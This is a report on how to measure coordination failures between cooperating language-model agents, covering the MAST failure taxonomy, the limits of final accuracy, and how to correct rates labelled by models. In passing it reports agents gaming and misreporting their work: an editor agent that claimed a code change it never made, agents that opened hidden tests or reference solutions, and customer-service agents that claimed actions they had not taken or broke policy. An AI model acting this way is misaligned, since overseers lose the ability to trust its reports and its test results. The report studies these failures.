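# Measuring Misalignment Between Cooperating AI Agents Beyond Task Accuracy

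## What misalignment between cooperating agents means

Inter-agent misalignment is a breakdown in cooperation between AI agents working on the same task. The agents have mismatched information, intentions or interpretations of the task, or one agent provides something useful that the others do not use. It occurs in multi-agent systems, where several agents built on language models work together by exchanging messages or sharing files. Developers have built such systems to write software, solve mathematics problems and operate apps for users. The agents can divide up a job, work on the parts at the same time and check each other's results, but all of this depends on the messages and files they share.

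*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent by its prompt (its starting state), its conversation so far (its current state), and its means of acting on its surroundings, such as calling a tool. The prompt usually gives the agent a role, for example programmer or tester. The developer decides which agents can talk to each other. MetaGPT and ChatDev both imitate a software company. MetaGPT passes work along an assembly line, while ChatDev splits development into phases and has two agents at a time discuss each sub-task. Other systems have a star layout, with a supervisor in the middle and specialists around it. Each run produces a trace, the full record of messages, reasoning, tool calls and results. The roughly 150 traces that Cemri and colleagues first read closely averaged more than 15,000 lines each.

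One of their traces shows this kind of breakdown. The researchers built a star-shaped team of agents on AppWorld, a benchmark that simulates everyday services such as email, a music player and a phone app. The supervisor receives the user's request and has access to their passwords and contact details, while each specialist knows one app and can read its documentation. In the trace, the supervisor tells the phone agent to log in with an email address and a password. The phone agent opens the documentation, which gives the username as the account's phone number. It tries the email address anyway, gets an "invalid credentials" error, and asks the supervisor for the correct username and password. It never mentions that the username should be a phone number. The supervisor does not ask what form the username should take, the logins keep failing, and the task fails.

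Cemri and colleagues label this information withholding, a term that implies no motive here. The phone agent had no reason to keep the format to itself, and it may not have noticed the line, since it entered the email address after displaying the documentation. If so, the failure began when the agent misread the page, and it didn't tell the supervisor about the format because it had missed it. The trace alone doesn't show whether this is what happened.

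### Three things called misalignment

In most writing on AI safety, "misalignment" means that an AI system is at odds with human intentions and values. *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment* (Carichon, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2025) points out that research on groups of agents also uses "alignment" to mean the fit between individual agents' objectives and those of the group. The failed login fits neither meaning, because the two agents had the same goal and nobody's values were at stake.

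An example from Carichon and colleagues illustrates three kinds of misalignment. After an earthquake, agents acting for a humanitarian organisation, two national governments and a logistics company have to deliver medical aid together. If the organisation's agent has information that a runway is closed but the logistics agent never receives it, the agents have failed to coordinate on a shared goal. If one government's agent demands priority for its own citizens while the company's agent protects the company's profit margin, their goals conflict. If all the agents agree on a plan that leaves out the people in greatest need, they have coordinated well but are misaligned with human values. This report is about the first kind, failed coordination between agents that share a goal.

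What counts as a failure depends on whether the agents share a goal. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) analyses more than 2,500 runs in which each agent works for its own principal, the person or organisation it represents. Some scenarios are cooperative, such as a lead agent compiling a legal document from specialists' files, and others are negotiations between a buyer and a seller. In one legal run, the lead agent failed by listing an expert report as not provided when another agent, which it had never contacted, held the file. A seller's agent that keeps its lowest acceptable price to itself, however, is doing its job. The two events look much the same in a log, since in both cases one agent has a fact that another lacks and no message shares it. A count of unshared facts therefore measures misalignment only where the agents have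 a common goal. Numerical scores of goal conflict also exist, but they measure something else.

Research on teams of agents also uses misalignment in the human-values sense. *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026) finds that groups of agents pursuing a business goal achieve it more effectively than individual agents but are less aligned with human values. Good teamwork is therefore not evidence of good conduct, so a measure of coordination should not be treated as a measure of safety.

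### The six failure modes in MAST

Later studies of failing agent teams often start from the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which Cemri and colleagues published with their traces. MAST defines 14 failure modes, which are types of breakdown that an annotator can mark as present or absent in a trace. Human readers and a language model labelled 1,642 traces from seven systems. Inter-agent misalignment, which covers six of the modes, accounts for 32.3% of all labelled failures, compared with 44.2% for system design and 23.5% for task verification.

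| Failure mode | What it means | Share of all labelled failures |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation reset | A dialogue restarts without good reason and may lose context and progress | 2.2% |
| Failure to ask for clarification | An agent faces unclear or incomplete data and does not request more | 6.8% |
| Task derailment | The work drifts away from the objective of the task | 7.4% |
| Information withholding | An agent has information that could affect others' decisions and does not share it | 0.8% |
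| Ignored input | An agent disregards or barely considers what another agent contributed | 1.9% |
| Reasoning-action mismatch | What an agent does departs from what it has just reasoned | 13.2% |

Cemri and colleagues illustrate ignored input with a problem about a painter who has twelve rooms to paint at seven hours each and has finished five. One agent calculates that 14 hours remain. It then reviews another agent's solution, which gives 49, and accepts that 49 is right, but still submits 14 as its final answer. In their example of task derailment, the assistant correctly finds that a man spent $4,500 on goats and cows, but then calculates how much money he has left and submits that number instead. Their example of failure to ask is an AppWorld run in which the Spotify agent requested an access token. The supervisor looked up the account's password, and the password ended up in place of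 the token.

Withholding information and ignoring another agent's input together make up less than 3% of the labels, though they are probably what most people would picture when they hear that agents fail each other. Reasoning-action mismatch alone makes up about 41% of the category, but it is the failure that least clearly belongs there.

### Where the category ends

The definition of reasoning-action mismatch doesn't require a second agent. An agent working alone can decide to search one file and then open another. *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* (Sebin, Jha and colleagues, 2026) applies MAST to 310 traces of an agent that diagnoses outages in IT systems by querying logs and metrics. The mismatch appeared in 94% of the traces when the agent ran on the model GPT-OSS-120B, and in 31% when it ran on Gemini-3-Flash. The paper describes inter-agent misalignment as covering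 how agents communicate with "each other or the environment". By that wording, a communication failure between an agent and its own tools would qualify.

Dropping reasoning-action mismatch altogether would still lose real cases. In a trace from HyperAgent, a system that repairs software, the navigator agent found the cause of a bug and worked out a fix, but sent the planner only the location of the relevant function and some surrounding code. Cemri and colleagues label this reasoning-action mismatch. In another HyperAgent trace, the navigator thought of a workaround and did not pass it on. They label that one information withholding, though it is hard to see how the two cases differ.

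Some failures between agents also fall under MAST's other categories. In HyperAgent, an editor agent claimed to have made a code change that it had not made, and the executor discovered this when its test failed. MAST classifies this as premature termination, under task verification. In ChatDev, the agent playing chief product officer ended a conversation without the chief executive's agreement, which counts as disobeying a role, a system design issue. Shekkizhar and colleagues include only failures that stem from the separation of the agents, not general weaknesses of the model. But their list includes lead agents that submit their work before other agents have replied, and agents that accept another agent's claim unchecked, while MAST places failures of checking outside inter-agent misalignment. They found no run in which an agent went back to a source to test another agent's factual claim.

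The shares in the MAST data allow a rough calculation of how much depends on this choice.

| What counts as inter-agent misalignment | Share of all labelled failures |
|---|---|
| Information withholding and ignored input only | 2.7% |
| The MAST category without reasoning-action mismatch | 19.1% |
| The MAST category as published | 32.3% |
| The MAST category plus disobeyed roles and premature termination | 40.0% |
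| The same plus missing, incomplete and incorrect verification | 57.3% |

These sums are crude because they include or exclude whole modes, while most modes mix failures inside one agent with failures between two. Even so, the same labels on the same traces can give misalignment rates from about 3% to 57%, depending on which modes are counted. Anyone who reports a misalignment rate from MAST labels should give a figure for each mode and name the modes included in the total.

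A better recount would reopen the traces, as Ishfaq and Melo (2026) did for part of the data in *ToMAS*. They wanted to turn cases of inter-agent misalignment into test questions about what one agent should have understood about another. Of the 423 traces with a label from that category, 258 came from mathematics runs in AG2, a general framework for building and coordinating agents. In those runs, a solver works with a partner that only executes code. Ishfaq and Melo excluded all 258 because such a partner has no knowledge or intentions for the solver to misjudge. They checked eight of these traces individually and excluded the rest because the runs pair the agents in the same way. They then coded 242 traces from the other systems, a pool that only partly overlaps with the original 423. In 39 of these, they found a clear case of an agent disregarding its partner's knowledge, beliefs, intentions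 or role.

The 39 qualifying traces don't show the true size of the category, because a trace also had to yield a clear question and answer, and many genuine breakdowns would not. The AG2 exclusion raises a more serious doubt about the published 32.3%. AG2 supplied 597 of the 1,642 MAST traces, more than a third, so a good part of that figure may describe a solver's trouble with what is effectively a calculator.

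### What a valid measure must do

Wherever the line falls, a measure of misalignment has to rise when misalignment rises. Experimenters can test this by damaging the collaboration on purpose. *AgentCollabBench* (2026), a benchmark for how agents collaborate, validates its metrics with "perturbation ladders", disturbances of increasing strength. In the AppWorld team, experimenters could delete a tenth, then a quarter, then half of what the phone agent writes to the supervisor, and a sound measure would rise at each step.

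The MAST shares would not pass, because each is a fraction of all failures. Step repetition makes up 15.7% of the labels. If the number of step repetitions doubled and nothing else changed, the share of inter-agent misalignment would fall from 32.3% to 27.9%, even though the agents coordinated no better. The shares are fine for describing the data, which is how Cemri and colleagues use them, but a score for comparing systems needs a different denominator, such as the number of runs or, better, the number of times an agent had something that another agent needed.

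The misalignment score should also stay the same when only the skill of the individual agents changes. This is hard to achieve. Cemri and colleagues ran ChatDev on 100 programming tasks with each of two open models, keeping the roles and conversation pattern the same. With Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, they found 20 cases of reasoning-action mismatch and 9 of task derailment. With CodeLlama-7B, a much weaker model, they found 93 and 76. A weaker model may well be worse at cooperating as well as programming, so the increase does not prove the labels wrong, but the counts cannot be used to separate the two effects. A cleaner test would be to improve one agent's private work without changing its messages, for example by giving the phone agent a more reliable way to write its commands. If the misalignment score then fell, it would be measuring skill.

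Coordination may be separable from skill. *Global Coherence* (2026) examines teams that are wrong even though every agent in them is right, and it gives formal conditions for such failures that do not depend on model capability. In its studies, the predicted failures persisted when the way the models were run changed, and disappeared once the missing state had an owner.

Finally, the number must be computable without knowing whether the run succeeded. A reader who knows that a run failed will look for the cause and find many candidates in 15,000 lines. The resulting labels correlate with failure partly because the reader already knew about it, so they can't be used to explain it. In one test on ChatDev and MetaGPT, Cemri and colleagues hid the outcome from their model annotator. Reasoning-action mismatch appeared in both successful and failed runs, while information withholding appeared only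 in failed ones.

Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, studied debates in which agents argue over several rounds towards a common answer. They labelled 500 successful debates with the outcome hidden and found at least one error in 91.2% of them. Reasoning errors occurred in 35% of successful debates and 35% of failed ones, while coordination errors occurred in 14% of successful debates and 53% of failed ones. This is what we would expect if coordination matters in its own right. But the list of error types came from 3,211 debates that the researchers already knew had failed, so it may cover the errors typical of failure better than those that successful teams make, which could explain some of the gap in coordination errors.

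## Why final accuracy is a weak measure of misalignment

Most evaluations of agent teams report downstream accuracy, the share of tasks on which a grader judges the team's final output correct. This figure is easy to collect and compare, but it depends on the agents' individual skill, the amount of computation they use and the evidence they can consult, as well as on how well they coordinate. Many combinations of these factors give the same score, so a developer can't infer from a score of 70% how often the agents ignored or misread each other. A rise to 75% doesn't show that they now do so less often, because any of the other factors may have improved instead.

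### Two teams with the same score

A made-up example shows how far apart two teams with one score can be.

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with misalignment | 10% | 40% |
| Accuracy in aligned runs | 75% | 80% |
| Accuracy in misaligned runs | 25% | 55% |
| Overall accuracy | 70% | 70% |

Team B does better in its misaligned runs because its last agent solves the task again by itself before submitting. This agent often gets the right answer even when the other agents have sent it something wrong or nothing.

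Write m for the misalignment rate, a for accuracy in aligned runs and b for accuracy in misaligned runs. Then:

accuracy = (1 − m) × a + m × b

Final accuracy is 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.70 for Team A and 0.6 × 0.80 + 0.4 × 0.55 = 0.70 for Team B. An evaluator who knows only the final accuracy has one equation with three unknowns, a, b and m. To find a and b, the evaluator would have to sort the runs into aligned and misaligned ones, and could then get m by counting the misaligned runs.

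Changes in accuracy are just as ambiguous. Team B's developers could raise accuracy to 75% by halving the misalignment rate to 20%. They could also leave the rate at 40% and give the last agent a better model, so that it rescues 67.5% of the misaligned runs. If it rescued 75% of them, accuracy would rise to 77.5% even if the misalignment rate had risen to 50%.

Improvements in coordination can also be hard to detect from accuracy. Halving Team A's misalignment rate, from 10% to 5%, raises its accuracy by only 2.5 points. An experimenter would need about 5,100 runs of each version of the team to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level. Counting misaligned runs directly would take about 430 runs of each version, if the labels had no errors. Both figures assume that a and b stay constant when m changes. In practice, a hard task may make both misalignment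 and individual failure more likely, in which case fixing the coordination would raise accuracy by less than the formula predicts.

### What else moves the score

Real teams also reach the same score in very different ways. In *When Agents Coordinate*, Destefanis and Aste (2026) asked teams of coding agents to write a function whose specification they had split into four parts and distributed among the agents. In one set of runs, teams of two, four and eight agents all succeeded ten times out of ten, but they sent an average of 6.1, 28.5 and 71.3 messages per run. More messages need not mean more misalignment, since four agents in each eight-agent team held no part of the specification and had to ask the others for everything. But the success rate doesn't measure how much the agents communicated or whether misalignment was a cause. In some of the study's runs, agents also opened the hidden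 tests or the reference solution, which can lead to a correct program without any coordination. Work on GEMMAS, a set of metrics computed from interaction logs, likewise found similar accuracy with different processes.

Models with better individual skills can form teams that perform worse. *CRAFT* (2026) tests teams in which several directors, each with partial information, guide a builder. Frontier models scored higher than the other models on spatial reasoning (0.83 against 0.66) and on modelling what their partners know (0.64 against 0.50), but their teams made less progress on the task (0.39 against 0.53). Team progress alone would suggest that the frontier models were weaker.

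Final accuracy also depends on how much computation a team uses. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* reports that token use accounts for 80% of the variance in performance on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web. A team may therefore beat a single agent because it uses more tokens, whether or not its members work well together.

A team's score depends partly on factors outside the team, such as the simulated customer and the grader. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, compared single agents with three-agent customer-service teams, using a language model to play the customer. In one airline comparison, the team scored 45.3% and the single agent 42.7%, a difference within the margin of error. When the researchers switched to the benchmark's default customer model, the team led by 10 points, although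 neither system had changed. Grading also affects scores. According to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Opus 4.5 went from 42% to 95% on CORE-Bench after its testers fixed faulty grading and tasks and gave the model a less restrictive setup.

Developers who train teams of agents on their final results face the same difficulty, which Zhang (2026) calls credit diffusion in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*. If every agent receives equal credit for the team's result, developers learn little from it about whose behaviour to reinforce.

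### Errors in debates that succeed

Pitre and colleagues looked directly at how process and outcome are related in debates between agents. They ran 7,300 task instances from eight datasets, covering medicine, finance, ethics, programming and general knowledge. In the usual set-up, three, five or seven agents first answered independently and gave a confidence score. They then read each other's answers and explanations and could revise their own, for up to five rounds. If they still disagreed, a moderator chose among their answers. Of the 7,300 runs, 3,543 ended with a wrong answer. The researchers drew their list of errors from the 3,211 of these that lasted more than one round. Language models summarised each of these debates, proposed error tags and helped sort the tags into six broad categories.

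To check the list, three people annotated each of 200 randomly chosen failed debates. They first described what had gone wrong in their own words, without seeing the researchers' categories, which would have influenced what they looked for. Of the errors they described, 93.4% fitted one of the detailed labels and 98.1% fitted a broad category. The annotators then labelled the debates using the list. Their agreement was 0.82 for broad categories and 0.73 for detailed labels on the Jaccard index, which is the number of labels annotators shared divided by the number of different labels they used in total. The automatic labels matched the final human labels with F1 scores of 0.91 for broad categories and 0.84 for detailed labels, where 1 would mean no missed or spurious labels. All 200 debates had failed, so nobody has checked the automatic labels this way on successful debates.

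The 500 successful debates, labelled with the outcome hidden, had also lasted more than one round and came from the six non-programming datasets. The researchers compared them with 2,277 failed debates from the same datasets, weighted to match the mix of datasets among the successful ones.

| Type of error | Successful debates | Failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery: the group fails to repair an error or keep a correction | 37% | 94% |
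| Consensus: the group agrees too early or keeps switching answers | 51% | 93% |
| Coordination: roles, moderation or turn-taking cause or worsen an error | 14% | 53% |
| Communication: agents fail to share, challenge or answer each other's points | 35% | 18% |
| Reasoning: an agent misreads the task or draws an invalid inference | 35% | 35% |
| Tools and evidence: agents misuse or overlook evidence | 39% | 38% |

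Errors occurred in 91.2% of the successful debates, with an average of 2.4 per debate, so a correct answer is poor evidence that the agents worked together well. In half of the successes, for instance, the agents agreed before anyone checked the answer or went back and forth without good reason.

The coordination row shows that failure carries some information about coordination. If successes and failures were equally common, as they nearly were across the 7,300 runs, a debate with a coordination error would have failed 79% of the time and a debate without one 35% of the time. But a single failure is weak evidence of a coordination error, since only about half of the failed debates had one. Accuracy is also a weak basis for ranking teams. Even if every team had the rates in the table, a team with accuracy ten points higher would have a coordination error rate only about four points lower,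 and the example of Teams A and B shows why the rates probably differ between teams.

The gap is probably smaller than it looks, partly because the list of errors came from failed debates. The labelling prompts also differed. The prompt for failed debates presupposed failure and asked the model for its causes, while the prompt for successes allowed an empty list. The communication row shows that the two procedures are not equivalent. Communication errors seem to be twice as common in successes, which Pitre and colleagues attribute mostly to minor lapses that only the procedure for successes picked up, so they interpret only large differences. Some labels also depend on the outcome by definition. The largest type of coordination error is a moderator or supervisor who "selects poorly", fails to settle a conflict or amplifies an error, and a moderator who picks the wrong answer makes the debate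 fail. The same is true of persisting in a wrong framing of the question, which appeared in 60% of failures and 8% of successes.

Debates also tolerate misalignment unusually well, because agents typically see the whole question and can answer it alone. About 63% of the debates that ended correctly started with a correct majority, so the discussion only had to preserve it. Poor information sharing appears in just 29 of the 3,211 failures, probably because the procedure shows each agent what the others have written. When a team builds a program from parts, a single mismatch between two parts can make every test fail, so accuracy may follow misalignment more closely, with fewer successes containing errors. The study does not include software teams or teams that work mainly through files and shared memory, so its 91.2% figure can't be assumed to hold for them.

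### A gain that came from better evidence

Pitre and colleagues also compared set-ups that differed in one respect and ran on the same questions. Retrieval, which gave agents supporting passages or tool output along with the question, had the biggest effect. On HotpotQA and MuSiQue, two sets of questions that require linking several facts, the failure rate fell from 74.6% without retrieval to 36.4% with it.

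This gain came without any change to the teams' structure, and changing the structure had much less effect. Going from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures. Reasoning errors became rarer, but groups more often overrode a member who had the right answer. Adding a supervisor reduced switching between answers but not the number of failures, and assigning roles had no detectable effect.

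On HotpotQA, one three-agent team scored 39% with the question alone and 71% with assigned roles. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dividing the labour, because one of the roles, the evidence reader, also came with access to supporting text.

Retrieval also made premature consensus and wrong framing less frequent, probably because agents that had the relevant passage had less reason to settle on a guess. A developer who tracked these errors alongside accuracy would have seen both improve and might have attributed the accuracy gain to better teamwork. Process labels therefore don't automatically resolve the ambiguity of accuracy, since they can also change with what the agents know.

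### The case for accuracy

People who deploy agent teams mostly want correct results, and grading the steps agents take can be unreliable. Anthropic's evaluation guide warns that tests requiring a fixed sequence of steps fail too easily, because agents find valid approaches that the designers did not foresee. It advises developers to "grade what the agent produced, not the path it took". The company's post on its research system makes the same point about teams, noting that one agent may search three sources and another ten from the same starting point, and both may be right. Both texts still give the process some weight. The post asks for the right outcome and "a reasonable process", and the guide advises against trusting a score until someone has read some of the transcripts.

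Some misalignment is also harmless. In Yang and Shi's customer-service teams, an orchestrator talks to the customer and tells a database agent which changes to make, but it cannot see the definitions of the database tools. Across 13 combinations of model and domain, only 25% of its 2,744 orders went through exactly as issued. Another 13% named a tool that does not exist and 19% used argument names that the tool does not accept, but in both cases the team corrected the order before carrying it out. A strict count of mismatches would include these corrected orders, even though the customer got the intended change. The database agent refused or diverted another 41% of the orders and reported back, so the misalignment in these teams cannot all be called harmless. The teams did worse than the single agents overall, and Yang and Shi count the unexecuted orders among the drawbacks of dividing the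 work.

Accuracy is most informative when no agent can succeed alone. In a split-information task, where each agent holds only some of the necessary facts, Team B's last agent could not make up for a failed exchange, so b would be close to zero and m would be roughly 1 − accuracy / a. An experimenter can estimate a by giving one agent all the facts. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) does this with tasks that a single fully informed agent can solve, so a team's shortfall reflects its coordination.

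Even then, a team can be right by luck. In another version of Destefanis and Aste's task, two agents held rules that contradicted each other on whether a quantity of zero is valid. The tests enforced one of the rules, but the agents weren't told which. A team that noticed the conflict and discussed it still failed if it settled on the other rule, while a team that never noticed the conflict could pass.

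### Risk, cost and harder tasks

One reply to the defence is that a correct result can hide a dangerous process. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) had a language model check the transcripts of three customer-service agents for violations such as breaking a policy, misstating it or claiming to have done something they had not. Depending on the model and domain, 27% to 78% of successful runs contained a violation. Disqualifying the runs with violations changed the ranking of the models. In a similar analysis, *Willful Disobedience* (2026) found at least one violation in 48 of 58 runs with perfect scores.

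These studies tested single agents, so they show a blind spot of outcome scores in general, not misalignment between agents. In a team, the equivalent would be an orchestrator that ignores its policy adviser and promises a forbidden refund, but still passes because the grader only inspects the database. The size of the problem also depends heavily on what counts as a violation. One common violation in *Willful Disobedience* was writing to the user and calling a tool in the same message, which may make no difference to the customer. In two single-agent runs by Yang and Shi, a judge model flagged 15.0% and 9.9% of the successful conversations for policy violations. Both figures are upper bounds, because nobody manually checked the flags for things the agent had failed to do. Even so, a violation in one out of ten successful conversations would be too many for an airline.

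The easier objection to answer is that final accuracy ignores the resources agents use. When Yang and Shi removed the spending limit, their team of agents at best matched the single agent's accuracy while using 5.5 times as many tokens, a difference that accuracy alone doesn't show. But a developer can record tokens and time alongside accuracy without measuring misalignment, and high resource use does not prove that the agents misunderstood each other.

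Harder tasks pose a more serious problem, because a team may have been relying on individual agents to solve tasks alone when the team is misaligned. Suppose Teams A and B move to tasks that an agent working alone rarely solves, so that accuracy in misaligned runs falls to 10% for both while everything else stays the same. Team A's overall accuracy drops from 70% to 68.5%, while Team B's drops to 52%.

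Destefanis and Aste observed a steeper fall when they divided an eight-step invoice calculation among more agents. Teams of two and four agents succeeded in nine runs out of ten, while teams of eight, with one step each, failed all ten. The instructions for the tax step were to pass on unrounded figures, and those for the formatting step were to round once at the end. In the smaller teams, one agent handled both steps and could reconcile the instructions. In the teams of eight, the two agents responsible for these steps discussed rounding in every run but never settled it. *Silo-Bench* (2026) reports a similar trend. Compared with a single agent that has all the information, teams of two had success rates 15% to 49% lower, and teams of fifty had success rates 80% to 100% lower on the two harder levels of task.

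A small team's good score is thus a poor guide to how a larger team will perform. A measure of misalignment would not necessarily have given better warning. In the four-agent invoice teams, a single agent held both instructions, so there was no mismatch over rounding to detect. To anticipate the problem, a developer would have had to ask which agent would be responsible for the rule once the steps were divided.

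Accuracy is a reasonable way to choose between two finished systems if future tasks will resemble the test tasks, the grader checks everything the user cares about, and the developer also records the cost. It is much less useful for deciding what to repair. Removing all misalignment would raise Team B's accuracy by up to ten points and Team A's by at most five, but both teams score 70%, so accuracy alone doesn't show which would gain more.

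## Reading traces by hand and with model annotators

The most direct way to find out what went wrong between agents is to read their traces. A reader can notice that one agent ignored another's correction even when the final answer is right. But reading is slow, and readers disagree. A language model can label the traces instead, though its mistakes then affect every rate computed from those labels. MAST is the best-documented example of both approaches.

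### From open notes to fourteen labels

Cemri and colleagues chose five systems and two kinds of task, programming and mathematics, to get varied material. Six experts read 150 traces without a predefined list of failures and noted in their own words what had gone wrong, a practice known as open coding. They compared new notes with earlier ones, grouped those that described the same behaviour, and stopped when further reading produced no new types of failure. Each expert spent more than 20 hours on this, which comes to at least 48 minutes of expert time per trace.

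The groups became a draft list of failure modes. Three annotators independently applied it to five randomly chosen traces, and their agreement was poor, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.24. They discussed the disagreements and revised the list by rewriting definitions and adding, merging or deleting modes. They did this for three rounds of five traces each and spent about ten hours in total resolving disagreements. In the final rounds, kappa averaged 0.88.

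The list had 18 modes in the first round and 17 in the next two. Annotators used the published list of 14 only in a further round, on two systems they had not used to develop it. Kappa in that round was 0.79, and this lower figure is therefore the better guide to how consistently people apply the published list.

### What kappa measures

Kappa corrects for the agreement that two annotators would reach by chance. Suppose that two people check 100 traces for one failure mode.

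| | Second annotator: present | Second annotator: absent |
|---|---|---|
| First annotator: present | 10 | 5 |
| First annotator: absent | 5 | 80 |

They agree on 90 traces. But each of them marks the mode in 15% of traces, and two people who did so at random would still agree 74.5% of the time (0.15 × 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.85). Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most that was possible:

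kappa = (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745) = 0.61

If the second annotator had marked nothing at all, the two would still have agreed on 85 traces, but kappa would have been 0.

The rise from 0.24 to 0.88 shows that the early definitions were too vague and that three people could learn to apply better ones consistently. A newcomer working only from the written definitions might not do as well, since the three had spent ten hours in discussion. The three could also agree on a wrong label, for example by all marking information as withheld when the agent had never noticed it.

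Fifteen traces also contain few examples of rare modes. Information withholding appeared only twice in 400 later runs with open models. At that rate, there is a 93% chance that 15 random traces contain no case of it, and the annotators would then have agreed only that it was absent.

### Correcting a model annotator's errors

Cemri and colleagues used OpenAI's o1 to label all 1,642 traces, at an average cost of about $1.80 per trace. They tested o1 with and without labelled examples in its prompt, comparing its labels with the experts' on held-out traces.

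| | Without examples | With examples |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: share of all decisions that match the experts' | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Precision: share of the model's labels that the experts also gave | 0.68 | 0.833 |
| Recall: share of the experts' labels that the model found | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.58 | 0.77 |

Correcting a rate also requires the specificity, which is the share of absent modes that the annotator correctly leaves unmarked. It can be derived from the other figures. Take 1,000 decisions, each about one mode in one trace, and let P be the number of decisions where the experts marked the mode as present. The model finds 0.77P of these and misses 0.23P. A precision of 0.833 means one false label for every five correct ones, or about 0.154P false labels. An accuracy of 0.94 means 60 errors, so 0.23P + 0.154P = 60 and P is about 156.

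| | Model: present | Model: absent |
|---|---|---|
| Experts: present | 120 | 36 |
| Experts: absent | 24 | 820 |

Specificity is therefore 820/844, or about 0.97. Without examples it is about 0.94, so the examples roughly halved the rate of false labels.

The rate that an annotator reports consists of the cases it finds plus its false labels:

observed rate = recall × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

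Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

With a recall of 0.77 and a specificity of 0.97, the corrected rate is (observed rate − 0.03) / 0.74. If the model marks a mode in 20% of runs, the corrected rate is 23%. If it marks the mode in 10%, the corrected rate is 9.5%, because false labels outnumber missed ones when a mode is rare. Labeling errors also make improvements look smaller. A true fall from 30% to 20% would appear as a fall from 25.2% to 17.8%.

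The accuracy of these corrections depends on the validation. Across all the agreement studies, three experts each labelled only 21 traces, and the held-out traces came from that set. Even if all 21 had been used for validation, they would have given only 294 decisions, with a mode present in about 46 of them. The margin of error on the recall of 0.77 would then be about plus or minus 12 percentage points.

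### Rare modes

The average error rates can't hold for every mode. For information withholding, they turn the observed rate of 0.5% in the 400 runs into a corrected rate of −3.4%, which is impossible. The annotator used that label so rarely that its false-label rate for it must have been far below 3%, but its recall for that mode could be anything.

Pooled agreement hides this kind of gap. Suppose two annotators check 100 traces for 14 modes. For each of 13 modes, they agree that 18 traces show the mode and 80 don't, and they disagree on two, so kappa is 0.94. For the last mode, each annotator marks two traces, with none in common, so kappa is −0.02. The pooled kappa for all 14 modes is still 0.93.

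Cemri and colleagues give one kappa for all modes together. They also warn that an automatic annotator may confuse modes with similar symptoms, some of which correlate at up to 0.63. *The Collaboration Tax* instead reports agreement separately for each of its dimensions. One dimension is whether agents established shared facts, for example by confirming a count before relying on it. On this dimension, four experts reached a Fleiss' kappa (a version for more than two annotators) of only 0.398.

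Small counts also make conclusions about rare modes fragile. In the outcome-blind test on ChatDev and MetaGPT, for example, information withholding appeared only in failed runs. The published percentages are consistent with 30 runs of each system, 38 failures among the 60 runs, and the information-withholding label on one failed run per system. If two labels were placed at random among the 60 runs, both would land on failed runs about 40% of the time.

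Combining modes into one rate doesn't solve the problem, because false labels add up. If a run counts as misaligned when it has any of the six MAST misalignment modes, and each mode has an independent 3% chance of a false label, then about 17% of aligned runs would count as misaligned. A developer who wants a combined rate should measure the annotator's recall and specificity for the combined label.

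### Shares of labels and rates of runs

The best-known MAST figures are shares of labels, and they depend heavily on the sample. Cemri and colleagues put inter-agent misalignment at 36.9% in the April 2025 version of their paper, which covered about 200 traces, and at 32.3% in the October 2025 version, which covered 1,642. The mix of systems and models affects these shares, so the drop doesn't mean that agents had become better at cooperating. AG2, ChatDev and MetaGPT supply 83% of the October traces, while AppWorld, HyperAgent and OpenManus together supply 5%.

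The counts for the 400 runs with open models, all using the same 100 programming tasks, show how much the mix can matter.

| System and model (100 runs each) | Misalignment labels | All labels | Misalignment share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatDev, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 34 | 293 | 11.6% |
| MetaGPT, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 32 | 213 | 15.0% |
| MetaGPT, CodeLlama-7B | 139 | 580 | 24.0% |
| ChatDev, CodeLlama-7B | 279 | 801 | 34.8% |

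With Qwen, ChatDev has slightly more misalignment labels than MetaGPT, but they make up a smaller share of its labels because it also repeats steps far more often. The share of labels is also very different from the share of runs. When ChatDev ran on CodeLlama, misalignment made up only 35% of the labels, but reasoning-action mismatch alone put 93% of runs in that category. The Stanford AIMS Lab's catalogue entry, *MAST (Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy)*, lists 1,242 traces and no open models, so shares computed from it would differ again.

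Other researchers sometimes treat the labels as causes. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, write that agent teams fail "in production" 41% to 87% of the time, mostly because of coordination defects, but Cemri and colleagues measured these failure rates on benchmarks. The coordination defects that Nechepurenko and Shuvalov list also correspond to all three MAST categories, so almost any failure with a MAST label would count as a coordination defect. A label records that a breakdown occurred in a run, but the run might have failed even without that breakdown.

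Rates also depend on how much the agents communicate. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), which studies when an agent should consult a stronger model, notes that several misalignment modes can't occur without communication. On software repair tasks, systems with externally scheduled consultations had many cases of ignored input. An agent that never consults anyone can't ignore advice, so its low rate of ignored input isn't evidence of good teamwork.

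The failures found also depend on who or what reads the traces. *MASIF* (2026), a benchmark of "implicit failures", used Gemini 3.1 Pro to label 1,828 traces. Two people then independently audited 45 of them and found 21 failures that the model had missed, in 11 traces. Five of these failures were found by both auditors, and each of the other 16 by only one. The capture-recapture method, which estimates a total from the overlap between two samples, suggests that the model may have missed as many as 34 failures in the 45 traces, if the auditors worked independently and every failure was equally easy to find. Human labels are therefore an imperfect standard for measuring a model's recall. Model annotators can also disagree with each other. In *MAESTRO* (2026), judge models that received the same final response and correct answer sometimes assigned different types of failure.

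### Finding the step that caused a failure

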